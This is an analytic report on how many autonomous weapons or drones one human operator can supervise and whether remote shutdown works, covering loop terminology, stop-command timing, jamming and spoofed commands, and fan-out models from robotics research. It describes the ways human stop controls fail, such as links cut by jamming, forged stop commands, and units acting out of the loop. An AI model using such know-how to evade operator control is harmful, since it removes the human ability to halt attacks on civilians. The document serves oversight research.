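# How Many Autonomous Weapons One Operator Can Supervise, and What That Means for Remote Shutdown

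## Remote shutdown, supervision and span of control

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further action by an operator. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that governs these weapons, defines them in nearly those words. The US Navy has carried an automatic gun on its ships since 1980, before the current debate about such weapons began. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that can fire by themselves while a person supervises. Small armed drones now have some of the same abilities, and one person can launch several of them together.

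A common reassurance about autonomous weapons is that a human can shut them down from a distance. Remote shutdown, or a remote stop, is a command that makes the weapon cease its attack by holding fire, circling, returning, landing or destroying itself. Horowitz and Scharre (2015) point out in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* that a single failure could in theory lead an autonomous weapon to attack many wrong targets. The sooner a stop takes effect after the first wrong attack, the more further wrong attacks it can prevent.

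### Approving, watching or letting go

The usual vocabulary describes where a person stands in relation to the "loop" of selecting and attacking a target.

With a human in the loop, the weapon waits for approval. An article in The Conversation gives the example of the Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its software selects a target using rules that people wrote, but doesn't launch until an operator presses a button to confirm. With a human on the loop, the weapon acts on its own while a person watches and can stop it. The Phalanx, the US Navy's automatic gun, can work this way. Once active, it selects incoming missiles and fires at them unless the operator presses an abort button. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene after launch. The Harpy, an Israeli munition, flies to a set area, searches for radar signals and dives on the source. It does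 this without human control, according to *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

If the operator looks away for half a minute, the Patriot holds its missile and misses the interception, while the Phalanx fires anyway. A person on the loop protects people only by acting in time, so the number of weapons per person affects safety most directly under this arrangement.

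Out-of-the-loop drones may already have killed people. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy says that around the middle of 2024, drones in a "Terminator mode" hunted Russian soldiers in a selected area near the front. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, reports that there were ten drones and at least two deaths. According to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, Kokhanovskyy said that "there is no connection to the drone at all", and no video either. His company has not repeated the trial. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the episode as reported but unconfirmed. If it happened as he described, no operator could have stopped those drones, however few there were.

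The labels mostly describe who chooses the target, but a reader can easily take them to describe who can stop the attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) classes "fire and forget" missiles as "in the loop" because a human identified the target, though SIPRI uses "fire and forget" for weapons that nobody can redirect in flight. SIPRI uses "in the loop" for a mode of the Harop, a successor to the Harpy, in which the operator supervises and can abort the dive. Most other writers would call that "on the loop".

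In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) would drop the "loop" terms for human control. Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the US directive, argues that they imply continuous oversight, which even conventional weapons lack. He imagines a missile with an AI seeker, launched where no radio link works, so that nobody can overrule it afterwards. In his view, human judgement is still present because a commander authorised the force and an operator launched the missile. That seems right as an account of who is responsible, but it does not protect the people below if the seeker locks on to the wrong aircraft.

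The operator's role can also change for the same weapon. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military uses of AI, says that human involvement can change during an operation. SIPRI reports that a Patriot crew can choose to approve launches or only supervise them, depending on the threat. The Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun, was originally designed to be fully autonomous. Prospective buyers worried that it would make mistakes, so the maker added a mode that requires a password and a manual firing command, and another that lets an operator watch and override. The maker said in 2017 that every user had chosen the password mode.

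The Phalanx is the more troubling case. Horowitz describes it as normally under direct human control, with an automatic mode for when there are more incoming threats than a human can track. The crew therefore moves from approving engagements to supervising them when they have the least attention to spare. There are good reasons to do this on a ship under missile attack, but it means that a weapon that is easy to supervise on most days can become very hard to supervise during an attack.

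### What the weapon does when the command arrives

A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area and then dives on its target, destroying itself. In the supervised designs that SIPRI describes, the operator can abort until a few seconds before impact, and can then order the munition to self-destruct, resume circling or, in some models, mainly the larger ones, return to base. Self-destruction ends the attack permanently, but debris still falls. Resuming circling spares the target for the moment but leaves an armed aircraft overhead, possibly with the same fault, so the operator has to watch it more closely than before. How long this lasts depends on the model, since the American Switchblade can stay up for about 10 minutes and the Harpy NG for 9 hours.

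A ground robot has the advantage of being able to stand still, but a shutdown has to stop both its movement and its weapon, and a command that halts the wheels does not necessarily stop the gun. Little detail on this is public. In 2017, SIPRI found that some robots had voice control, but only for non-critical functions and very basic orders such as "stop" or "follow me". It also cites published details on Trophy, an Israeli system that shoots down rockets aimed at an armoured vehicle. On a vehicle with no crew, Trophy reportedly shuts itself down if it loses contact with the remote operator. This is an example of lost-link behaviour, which is what designers have programmed a unit to do when contact fails. Shutting down is safer for bystanders but leaves the vehicle unprotected.

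Stopping a defensive gun means holding fire. The gun is bolted to a ship or a base, so nobody has to recover it, and the stop takes effect almost immediately, except for rounds already in the air. But if the incoming object really is a missile, aborting removes the last line of defence, and an operator who knows this has a reason to hesitate. The operator of a loitering munition has less reason to hesitate, because a mistaken abort usually wastes a munition or an opportunity.

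Operators cannot recall some weapons at all. Most loitering munitions have no means of returning, and those that find no target destroy themselves. Other weapons lack a usable link to the operator. The Brimstone, a British missile that can search an assigned area for armoured vehicles, operates with full autonomy once launched, although crews can guide it with a laser instead. Designers have a strong motive to do without a link because an enemy can jam it. Horowitz cites the disruption of remotely piloted systems in the war in Ukraine as an argument for autonomy. Autonomous weapons are therefore often most useful in conditions where a remote stop command is least likely to reach them.

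Britain, Germany and the United States each began developing loitering weapons that could attack with full autonomy, but abandoned them before they entered service. Cost and technical problems contributed to these decisions, but SIPRI also reports that the US Air Force was reluctant to own a weapon it could not control at all times.

Even when a weapon has a communications link, a stop command comes too late in the last stretch of its approach. A demonstration by the American drone-software company Auterion gives some idea of this stretch. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, describes an operator on a Maryland farm marking five points on the camera image of an old British tank, lifting a safety cover and pressing one button. Five small drones then took control, flew the remaining 200 metres on their own and struck the tank one after another with chalk-filled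 dummy bombs.

### Ten drones, or one swarm of ten

Span of control is the number of units one operator is responsible for at once, where a unit is one weapon or vehicle that can act without step-by-step human commands. The term comes from management, where it means the number of subordinates a manager can usefully direct. Management theorists looked for an ideal number for decades and did not find one, mainly because it depends on how similar the tasks are, how capable the subordinates are and what else the manager has to do.

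In 1933 V. A. Graicunas counted the relationships a manager might have to keep track of. A manager with n subordinates has n direct relationships with them, n(n − 1) between pairs of subordinates (counting each direction separately), and n(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) with subordinates in groups. Five subordinates give 5 + 20 + 75 = 100 relationships, and a sixth raises the total to 222. The formula shows why the number of subordinates one person can supervise depends on whether they affect one another. But no manager attends to all of these relationships, and the formula can't be used to estimate how many drones a person can watch.

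Independent units may have little effect on one another. Each has its own route and task, can fail in its own way, and needs separate attention when it does. SIPRI describes the simplest form of teamwork between machines as systems that share sensor or target information while each pursues its own goals. An operator with ten such drones still has to supervise each one separately.

A swarm is a group whose software coordinates its members towards a common goal, so a person can command the group as a whole. The software takes over most of the relationships Graicunas counted. In 2016 a US Navy research project had 13 boats identify, surround and harass a vessel under one human supervisor, and in the same year American fighter jets released 103 small surveillance drones that flew as a single swarm. Military planners expect that as numbers grow, controlling the group as a whole will become more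 practical than controlling each member.

How a stop command would travel through a swarm depends on how its members coordinate. SIPRI, drawing on earlier work by Scharre, describes the main possibilities. If a central planner directs every member, the command can be sent to the planner, but this arrangement needs a lot of bandwidth and is vulnerable to disrupted communications. Members that decide among themselves by voting or bidding can manage with less bandwidth, but they may need several rounds to agree, which takes time. In the loosest form, each member reacts to what its neighbours do, and the swarm can work without any messages between members. That makes the swarm hard to jam, but it also means operators cannot rely on a stop order passing from one drone to the next.

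Commanding a swarm as a single unit works well when the whole swarm has to stop, but not when only one drone does, and better radios would not change this. If one drone out of thirteen has targeted an ambulance, the operator must either single out that drone or halt all thirteen and abandon the mission. Whether a swarm counts as one unit or thirteen therefore depends on what the operator needs to do.

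### What "one operator controls N drones" leaves out

Supervising autonomous weapons involves three jobs: tasking, or telling units what to do; monitoring, or following what they are doing and whether they are working properly; and stopping, or intervening when one of them is going wrong, before it does harm. SIPRI reports Scharre's suggestion that if a swarm is too complex for one person, several people might divide the work, with one watching the health of the machines, another setting goals and another approving risky actions. The jobs can therefore be separated, and there is no reason to expect that one operator can handle the same number of units in each.

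Public claims that one operator can handle many drones are usually about tasking. InternetUA's *ШІ вперше керував бойовими дронами у системі рою* (2026), a Ukrainian-language news item about a test in Oklahoma by the American company Shield AI, includes a prediction that the ratio of one operator to one drone will disappear because one soldier will be able to assign tasks to a whole fleet. That may well be correct. In the test, the company's software recalculated routes and reassigned targets between aircraft in flight with no human involved, which is why tasking a fleet takes so little attention. But this ability also makes stopping a drone harder, because an operator who did not choose its current target, and may not know that the target has changed, has more to work out before deciding that the drone is making a mistake.

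The Navy's exercise with 13 boats calls for similar caution. One person supervised them all, but that does not show whether the person could have stopped a faulty boat in time. Testing this would require a different exercise, in which one boat develops a fault when the supervisor does not expect it.

Timing is the main reason one operator can assign tasks to more units than they can shut down in time. An operator can usually choose when to assign tasks and can do so one unit at a time, but a fault can begin at any moment. The operator then has to notice it, judge that it is a fault and not a correct attack that looks odd, and send the command, which the unit has to receive and act on. Each additional unit is another that can develop a fault, and it leaves the operator less attention for the others.

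The Department of Defense defines an operator-supervised weapon as one designed so that operators can intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". An alert operator with a working link to a single unit can plausibly do that. Anyone who sets or approves a span of control has to ask how many units one operator can supervise before the stop button is no longer a dependable safeguard.

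## How much time a remote stop has

Scharre (2016) wrote *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. His account of the risk of autonomous weapons centers on how long a human takes to regain control. Its main concept is "damage potential", the amount of damage a failing weapon could do before a human operator can correct it.

The damage an autonomous weapon could do after it fails grows with the time until the failure is corrected. It also grows with how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how large an area it can reach and how much harm each attack does. None of these factors depends on how often the weapon fails, so a very reliable weapon can still be dangerous if nobody can stop it when it does fail.

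Scharre compares four weapons that home in on enemy radars, and supposes that all four mistake friendly or civilian equipment for enemy radars. The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that the crew has already picked, and if it goes astray the crew can decline to fire another. A Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, but it can destroy only one wrong target. The other two are hypothetical drones with several missiles each. One needs a controller's approval for every strike, so the controller can prevent further wrong strikes by refusing. The other needs no approval and could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

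This is a thought experiment, and Scharre has no failure rates for such weapons, but his argument about consequences is hard to fault. He concedes that an operator may learn of a failure only after the first wrong attack, and he values the human mainly for limiting further harm. That makes sense for a gun or a drone with several missiles. But a drone that destroys itself on its target attacks only once, so after a wrong attack there is nothing left to stop.

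### The steps between fault and halt

Suppose a drone's software mistakes a bus for an army truck and the drone turns towards it. The operator may see no sign of the error at first, because the drone has no malfunction to report, as it would with a failing motor. The only cue may be a bend in its path on the map or a shape in the video. People often notice such cues late or not at all, and the operator may have to finish with another unit before responding. The operator then decides whether to stop the drone, selects it on the screen and sends the command. The command still has to travel over the link, and the drone has to turn away.

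The stop succeeds only if

*time for a cue to appear + time to notice it + wait behind other work + time to judge + time to select the unit and send the stop + link delay + time to comply < time to harm*

Time to harm runs from the start of the fault to the last moment when anyone can prevent the damage. Saving a second on the radio link helps exactly as much as saving a second on noticing the fault, so it makes sense to look first at the steps that take longest, which are usually the ones people carry out.

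Engineers do the same sum for civil drones that have to keep clear of other aircraft. NASA (2016) compared the time left until the two aircraft are closest with the time needed for the pilot's response, the exchange with air traffic control, the link delay and the aircraft's manoeuvre. Its diagram still had question marks in place of several durations. In *An Evaluation of Detect and Avoid (DAA) Displays for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Fern, Rorie and colleagues divided the pilot's part into detecting a threat, choosing a manoeuvre and executing it. They tested four displays with 12 active-duty pilots of the RQ-4, a large surveillance drone. Pilots responded faster overall with displays that gave more information. Moving the traffic picture from a separate screen onto the main map made no significant difference.

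Fern and colleagues adapted a timeline that separates a pilot's first upload to the aircraft from the final one, because a pilot may send the wrong heading and have to correct it. A supervisor who stops the wrong drone loses time in the same way. But these pilots each flew one aircraft, and a display alerted them to conflicts. Someone supervising ten weapons has a harder job, because there are more of them to watch and no alert when one has misidentified its target.

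Judging a situation can take a long time when the machine is hard to understand. Scharre recalls that after an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13, the astronauts and ground control needed 17 minutes to find the source of the strange instrument readings, even though the crew had heard the bang. A weapon's operator has an easier task in one respect, because they only need to see that the target is wrong and don't have to find the cause before stopping the weapon.

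### Sixty seconds, with twelve to spare

The figures in this example are illustrative. A drone is 1,500 m from a wrong target when the fault begins and flies toward it at 25 m/s, so it arrives after 1,500 ÷ 25 = 60 seconds. The operator takes 15 seconds from the start of the fault to notice it, then 30 seconds to judge the case and command a stop. The command takes another 3 seconds to reach the drone and take effect. These steps total 48 seconds, which leaves 12 seconds for any wait while the operator handles other units.

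Twelve seconds is little time if the operator is busy with another drone. If that drone also needs 30 seconds of judgement and the operator has only just turned to it, the first drone reaches its target before the operator gets back to it. The operator can get back in time only if the other case has 12 seconds or less left. How often the operator is too late depends on the number of units and how often each needs help, which is a queueing problem.

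The table keeps the 48 seconds fixed and changes only distance and speed. A negative margin means the stop comes too late even if the operator supervises only one drone.

| Distance when the fault begins | Speed | Time to harm | Left for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 m | 25 m/s | 120 s | 72 s |
| 1,500 m | 25 m/s | 60 s | 12 s |
| 1,500 m | 30 m/s | 50 s | 2 s |
| 1,200 m | 25 m/s | 48 s | 0 s |
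| 1,500 m | 50 m/s | 30 s | −18 s |
| 200 m | 25 m/s | 8 s | −40 s |

If a drone flies a fifth faster, the margin shrinks by five-sixths, because the operator still needs the same amount of time. The last row uses the distance that Auterion's drones covered on their own in the Maryland demonstration, at an assumed speed. An operator who has not been following the screen will not stop a drone in 8 seconds.

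The times for noticing and judging also vary a lot, which fixed figures don't show. An operator who usually notices within 15 seconds may need 30 on a bad day. The total is then 63 seconds, and the stop fails even when the operator is watching only one drone. Anyone who uses this sum to set a span of control should base it on slow response times, not average ones.

Judgement can also be much quicker than 30 seconds. Scharre retells a case from the Kosovo war, in which an American F-15E crew launched an AGM-130 at a suspected radar in Serbia on 17 April 1999. An officer in the aircraft steers this weapon using a camera in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field several hundred metres away. Judging and acting took about nine seconds. Using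 that figure instead of 30 seconds would raise the margin in the worked example from 12 seconds to 33. But the officer was already steering this weapon and watching its picture, and had no other weapon to attend to, so the case is good evidence of what one person can do with one weapon but weak evidence of what one person can do with ten.

A crew can also have a whole minute and still make the wrong decision. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises how an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado over Kuwait in March 2003, killing both airmen. The Patriot crew had "about one minute to decide whether to engage". Their display showed the Tornado as a radar-seeking missile coming straight at them, and the aircraft did not answer the electronic query used to identify friendly aircraft. The battery's own communications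 equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a partial picture of the airspace. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had held fire, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

More time would have helped that crew only if they had used it to question the display. Doing nothing would have saved the Tornado because this Patriot needed approval to fire, whereas a weapon that a person only supervises can fire unless that person stops it.

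### Weapons that leave no time to judge

Distance divided by speed gives the time to harm only for a weapon that has to fly to its target. A loitering munition that is still circling leaves more time, because it does no harm until it dives. An armed ground robot may leave almost none, because a person can already be within range when the fault begins. In that case the stop serves to limit the damage, as Scharre describes. If a faulty gun attacks a new target every 10 seconds, again an illustrative figure, it will have made four wrong attacks by the time a 48-second chain is complete, and seven if the operator first spends 30 seconds on another unit.

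Close defence against missiles leaves the least time for a remote stop. According to Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS*, the Phalanx gun has a range of a couple of miles, and supersonic anti-ship missiles cover half a mile to a mile every second. A missile would therefore reach the ship roughly two to four seconds after coming within range. Kunstmann (2025) writes in the US Navy article *Close-in Weapons Systems* that engineers created these guns to respond automatically, faster than people can react. Longer-range weapons are not much easier to supervise. The National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) describes the Sea Sparrow, a ship-defence missile whose operators only intervene in an automatic process. At its best ranges, the missile flies for 6 to 25 seconds. A wired button removes the link delay, but people still need time to notice a problem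 and judge it.

An operator can abort a missile in flight even in the Patriot's automatic mode, where the crew only supervises. Hawley (2017), who worked with the system for more than 35 years as a US Army psychologist, describes this option in *Patriot Wars*, but considers engagements with ballistic missiles too complex and too short for a person to take part directly.

Events after the loss of the Tornado support this. Commanders put the launchers on standby so that they could check again before any shot. On 2 April 2003 radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready". In automatic mode this amounted to an order to fire, which the officer either did not know or had forgotten. The missile found no ballistic missile and hit a US Navy F-18 instead, killing the pilot. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the officer had not terminated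 the engagement after launch. Hawley attributes that recommendation to hindsight and doubts that the launch crew knew for certain they had engaged the F-18. His reading is more convincing, because people don't abort a missile that they believe is heading for a real threat, however well the abort button works.

There is a serious case for accepting this in air defence. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* discusses Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor drone designed to destroy incoming drones without approval for each one, and argues that in a mass attack, waiting for approval could cause more deaths than it prevents. That is plausible where the targets are incoming drones and friendly aircraft stay out of the area. A person then has to exercise judgement earlier, when deciding whether to switch on the automatic mode and where it may fire. Designers can also leave the operator very little to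 decide. The American C-RAM gun, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds over bases, automatically blocks fire around friendly aircraft. Scharre reports that its operator only confirms that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), asks Congress to require a five-second window for human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with waivers for commanders and exclusions for time-critical defence. ARI explains its reasoning in *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, which relies partly on studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. With less than about three seconds, drivers could not form even a minimal picture of the situation, and their understanding kept improving up to about seven seconds. The same text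 estimates that the Patriot crew in the Tornado case had less than ten seconds. The British inquiry's figure of one minute is more credible because the inquiry had the flight recorder, the wreckage and witness statements.

A five-second window would help an operator who is already looking at the right unit. If the link and compliance take three seconds, as in the worked example, that leaves the operator only two seconds, which is below ARI's own lower bound. An operator who takes 15 seconds to notice anything would miss the window.

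### When the stop cannot arrive

A working link adds little delay. A radio signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel up to a geostationary satellite and back down, and much less over the ground, though the equipment at each end adds to this. If the link is jammed, the delay lasts as long as the jamming does, and even an attentive operator cannot shorten it.

Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that the operator of a remote weapon perceives it only through the interface, which has to allow both monitoring and deactivation. If the incoming signal fails, no cue reaches the operator, and if the outgoing signal fails, the operator may watch the whole error on video without being able to stop it.

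*Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) includes an interview with an officer whose unit jams Russian drones. Some of the drones are programmed to fly on when they lose the signal, and others to turn back to the last place where they had a stable one. By switching the jammer on and off, the unit can hold a drone of the second kind in one place until it runs out of fuel.

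The same unit also sends false commands while posing as the drone's operator. For a time it exploited a reconnect command that made drones drop their real controller and fall to the ground. An enemy would have even more reason to forge a stop command, since that could disarm a whole attack. Designers therefore have to make weapons check that a stop command is genuine without adding many seconds. Scharre calls it strange to cut the link on purpose so that there is nothing to forge, because doing so gives up any chance of regaining control while malware can still get in by other routes, such as during maintenance.

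On 2 December 2026, 29 jet-powered drones attacked Kyiv and its suburbs, killing nine people and injuring 47. According to Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the Ukrainian president quoted in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026), the city's defenders had jammed satellite navigation and the radio links to Russia's Shahed attack drones, so the drones picked targets with their on-board systems and struck essentially "anywhere". UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* gives the same adviser's account, so it isn't independent confirmation. He also seems to have inferred the drones' behaviour at least partly from where they hit.

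There is no sign that any Russian operator wanted to stop those drones. But if Beskrestnov is right, an operator who wanted to could not have, because the defenders had cut the link. They had good reason to, since a radio link also lets an operator aim. Anyone who relies on remote shutdown to protect civilians should expect the other side to jam the link, sometimes to protect the same civilians.

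Both armies look for ways round jamming, and these affect the remote stop differently. One way is to control the drone through an optical fibre that it trails behind it. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that such drones now make up 70% of those that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The fibre carries no radio signal to jam, so a stop command can get through as long as the fibre is intact, but its length limits how far the drone can fly. The other way is to let the drone finish the attack alone. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (in Norwegian), describes drones that pilots fly by hand until neural networks take over for the last stretch to the target. The attack can then continue despite jamming, but without supervision during the part of the flight when the time to harm is shortest.

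Remote links do not always fail. According to The Cipher Brief, armed Ukrainian ground robots held front-line positions under remote control for 45 days in a row in late 2025. Most of the long experience with supervised weapons comes from systems on ships, bases and crewed vehicles. Scharre notes that their operators have a wired connection and can walk over and disable the weapon by hand. Operators of remote drones have neither option, so that experience gives little support to claims about such drones.

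Giving an operator fewer units to supervise helps only when the link can carry the stop command. If a stop could get through in only 70% of faults, to take another illustrative figure, even a perfect operator with a single drone would fail in at least 30% of them.

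## Calculating how many units one operator can serve

In the worked example, a drone with a fault could wait 12 seconds for an operator who was busy with another one. How often the operator reaches a drone in time depends largely on how many units they supervise. Robotics researchers use a formula called fan-out to estimate the maximum number of units one person can keep working acceptably. The formula is more than twenty years old, but Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) still used it in *FleetScape* to choose fleet sizes for a trial with drone pilots.

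### The fan-out formula

Calculating fan-out requires two measurements. Neglect time (NT) is how long an operator can leave a unit alone before its performance falls below an accepted level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to deal with one unit after turning to it.

Suppose neglect time is 90 seconds and interaction time is 30. The operator deals with unit A for the first 30 seconds, and A then runs acceptably until the 120-second mark. In the meantime the operator can deal with B, C and D for 30 seconds each, and gets back to A just as it needs attention again. Three other units fit into A's neglect time, so the operator can handle four in all. In general NT/IT other units fit, and the first unit adds one:

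*FO = NT/IT + 1*

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, reached the same result from the share of the operator's attention that each robot takes. Each robot occupies the operator for IT out of every IT + NT seconds, a quarter of the time in this example. The shares cannot add up to more than the operator's full attention, so the maximum number of robots is the inverse of one share, (IT + NT)/IT, which is again four. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, gave the timeline version and called the result an upper bound.

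Olsen and Wood's 2004 conference paper *Fan-out* replaced neglect time with activity time, which runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or gets a new command. Their formula divides activity time by interaction time. If a robot keeps working while the operator deals with it, activity time equals NT + IT and the two formulas give the same result. If the robot is idle during the interaction, activity time equals NT and their formula gives one fewer robot.

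They made the change because neglect time was hard to measure. At first they put a robot at a random place in a simulated world, gave it a goal and timed how long it ran before it got stuck. These times were much longer than in actual use, where people stepped in early when they saw trouble coming, or gave the robot short, safe orders because they did not trust it with longer ones. A manufacturer's test with no operator present is likely to overstate neglect time in the same way, which would make the calculated fan-out too high.

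### What the formula assumes

The timeline with four units works only because each unit needs attention just as the operator finishes with the one before it. In practice, two units can need help at once, and then one of them has to wait. The formula also assumes that the operator knows immediately which unit needs help.

Crandall and colleagues also require that the robots be alike and that they be independent, meaning that no robot can do another's job or affect how well another performs. For a mixed team, their test is whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to deal with all the others. One robot that the operator can't leave alone for long therefore limits the whole team, however little attention the rest need.

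Interaction time also increases as the team grows. Olsen and Goodrich divide it into choosing which robot to help, understanding that robot's situation, planning what to do and giving the command. With more robots, the operator has more to choose from and more situations to understand again when switching between them. Olsen and Goodrich suspect that understanding the situation limits fan-out more than anything else. An interaction time measured with one unit is therefore too short to use for a team of ten.

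Interaction time can also be long to begin with. *Attention and Communication* (Nickerson and Skiena, 2005) cites a study of remote driving in which the average intervention took 161 seconds. With a neglect time of 600 seconds, that gives a fan-out of less than five, whereas an interaction time of 30 seconds would give 21.

For weapons, the biggest difficulty is defining the "accepted level" of performance. Robotics researchers usually measure progress towards a goal, and a robot that stops making progress wastes time until somebody helps it. A drone that mistakes a bus for an army truck would still score highly on that measure. Its neglect time has to be based on how long it can be left alone before it causes harm, which researchers can't find by timing how long it keeps flying.

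Nickerson and Skiena note that Olsen and Wood explicitly did not consider safety. Nickerson and Skiena use the example of semi-autonomous cars that need a remote driver at every traffic circle. If the cars can pull over, each one waits safely until the driver is free. If they have to keep moving, someone must space them so that no two reach a circle at once, and surrounding traffic can disrupt the spacing. A loitering munition can also wait for its operator, but only until it dives.

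### Maze races and the plateau at eight

Olsen and Wood tested their formula on simulated robots that searched a maze for ten targets. A "simple" robot headed straight for the goal its user set and stopped at the first obstacle. A "bounce" robot bounced off obstacles but got trapped in dead ends. A "plan" robot could see nearby obstacles and work out a path around them. The first volunteers took their pay without trying very hard, so the researchers had people race in groups of eight for cash prizes. Each person had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and the researchers measured fan-out as the average number of robots active at once.

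| Conditions | Simple | Bounce | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% obstacles | 1.46 | 2.94 | 5.11 |
| 22% obstacles | 1.84 | 3.36 | 9.09 |
| 35% obstacles, low-resolution screen | 1.12 | 2.47 | 3.97 |

With the smartest robots, thinning out the obstacles raised fan-out by nearly 80%. A screen too small to show the whole maze cut fan-out by more than a fifth. In another race, tripling the speed of the simple robots reduced it from 2.54 to 0.89, meaning that people could not keep even one robot going all the time. A figure for units per operator therefore means very little unless the terrain, display and speed are also described.

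The races support the formula fairly well. All three types of robot had the same controls, so if the formula holds, dividing activity time by fan-out should give about the same interaction effort for each. In the first set of races, the values were 3.06, 2.77 and 2.88, with no statistically significant difference. The effort did vary in the race with different speeds. For the bounce robots, it rose from about 2.5 when people kept fewer than two robots active to 3.5 when they kept more than four active. The researchers attributed this to the work of monitoring the robots and switching between them.

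Olsen and Wood counted active robots in these experiments instead of measuring where fanout levels off. They drew a curve with a plateau to explain the idea, but said that locating a real one would take too many trials. Later writers often associate these experiments with a limit of about eight robots. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (Becker, Ertel and McLurkin, 2014), for example, credits them with a "fanout plateau" of about eight robots, after which there were diminishing returns.

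Other experiments suggest a similar limit. *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots* (Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues, 2009) reports that performance in a search and rescue task improved when operators went from four robots to eight and got worse when they went from eight to twelve. In *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Crandall, Cummings and Nehme), 64 people directed teams of two, four, six and eight simulated vehicles to fetch objects from a building that would blow up after eight minutes. People collected more objects with each increase up to six vehicles, but no more with eight than with six.

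Teams of four also lost more vehicles in the explosion than teams of two, and teams of six lost more than teams of four. Losses were therefore already rising while the amount of useful work was still increasing. Setting the span of control at the plateau means accepting those losses. With autonomous weapons, the equivalent of a lost vehicle could be an attack that nobody stopped.

The drone trial by Xu and colleagues shows the same split. They estimated from three preliminary sessions and the planned rate of events that each drone would need attention every 263 seconds, for 24.8 seconds on average, and divided the first figure by the second to get about ten drones. Six experienced pilots then supervised 5, 10 and 15 drones inspecting simulated buildings. With ten, each drone covered almost as many inspection points as with five (38.2 against 39.6). But the pilots knew less about what the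 drones were doing. When the simulation paused for questions about which drones had stopped and why, their average score was 0.86 out of 1 with five drones and 0.63 with ten. Xu and colleagues conclude that pilots can supervise five to ten drones while maintaining awareness, which seems generous given that drop. Six pilots are too few to be sure, but the calculated maximum seems a much better estimate of how many drones a pilot can keep working than of how many a pilot can keep track of.

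### Adding the time a unit waits

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected the formula by adding wait time (WT), which is how long a unit that needs attention goes without it:

*FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1*

WT is the sum of the time a unit waits in a queue while the operator is busy with another unit and the time it waits because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs attention. The unit also waits while the operator works out what to do, but the equation already counts that as part of interaction time.

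If neglect time is 90 seconds, interaction time is 30 seconds and a unit waits another 30 seconds on average, fan-out falls from 4 (90/30 + 1) to 2.5 (90/60 + 1). Cummings and Mitchell present even the corrected figure as an upper limit on how many vehicles a person could control, not as a prediction.

The researchers ran an experiment with 12 people, aged 20 to 42, to measure how long the waits are. Nine were officer cadets or active-duty officers, and nine had flown aircraft, though none had operated drones in service. Each person supervised four simulated drones that attacked enemy air defences. The drones started with planned routes and targets. The operator watched their progress, changed the plan when something unexpected happened and answered questions from a simulated superior.

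The researchers compared four levels of automation, with three people at each:

- **Manual:** a table of text listed targets, arrival times and the next expected action.
- **Passive:** a coloured timeline showed the same information.
- **Active:** the computer also marked busy periods ahead and recommended schedule changes to relieve them.
- **Superactive:** the computer armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

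The last of these, management by exception, comes closest to a human on the loop. The operator still had to judge whether each attack was appropriate. After 90 to 120 minutes of training and a qualifying test, everyone completed two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a change of plan and one with 13.

The mean waits were 81.5 seconds while the operator was dealing with a drone, 35.0 seconds in the queue and 263.7 seconds because the operator had not noticed that a drone needed attention. This last kind of wait made up 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Software that shortens the queue would not have reduced most of the waiting.

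Adding these waits, caused by unnoticed problems, to the original formula lowered predicted capacity in the harder session by 36 to 67%, depending on the level of automation. The drop was 36% even at the superactive level, where the computer armed and fired unless the operator objected.

In this experiment, the active level's advice was meant to relieve operators but unexpectedly drew their attention away from the drones. Operators became fixated on the computer's warnings about busy periods and kept trying to perfect the schedule. Following a recommendation removed one conflict but sometimes created another. Difficult changes of plan then piled up late in the session, and these operators were not effectively controlling their four drones.

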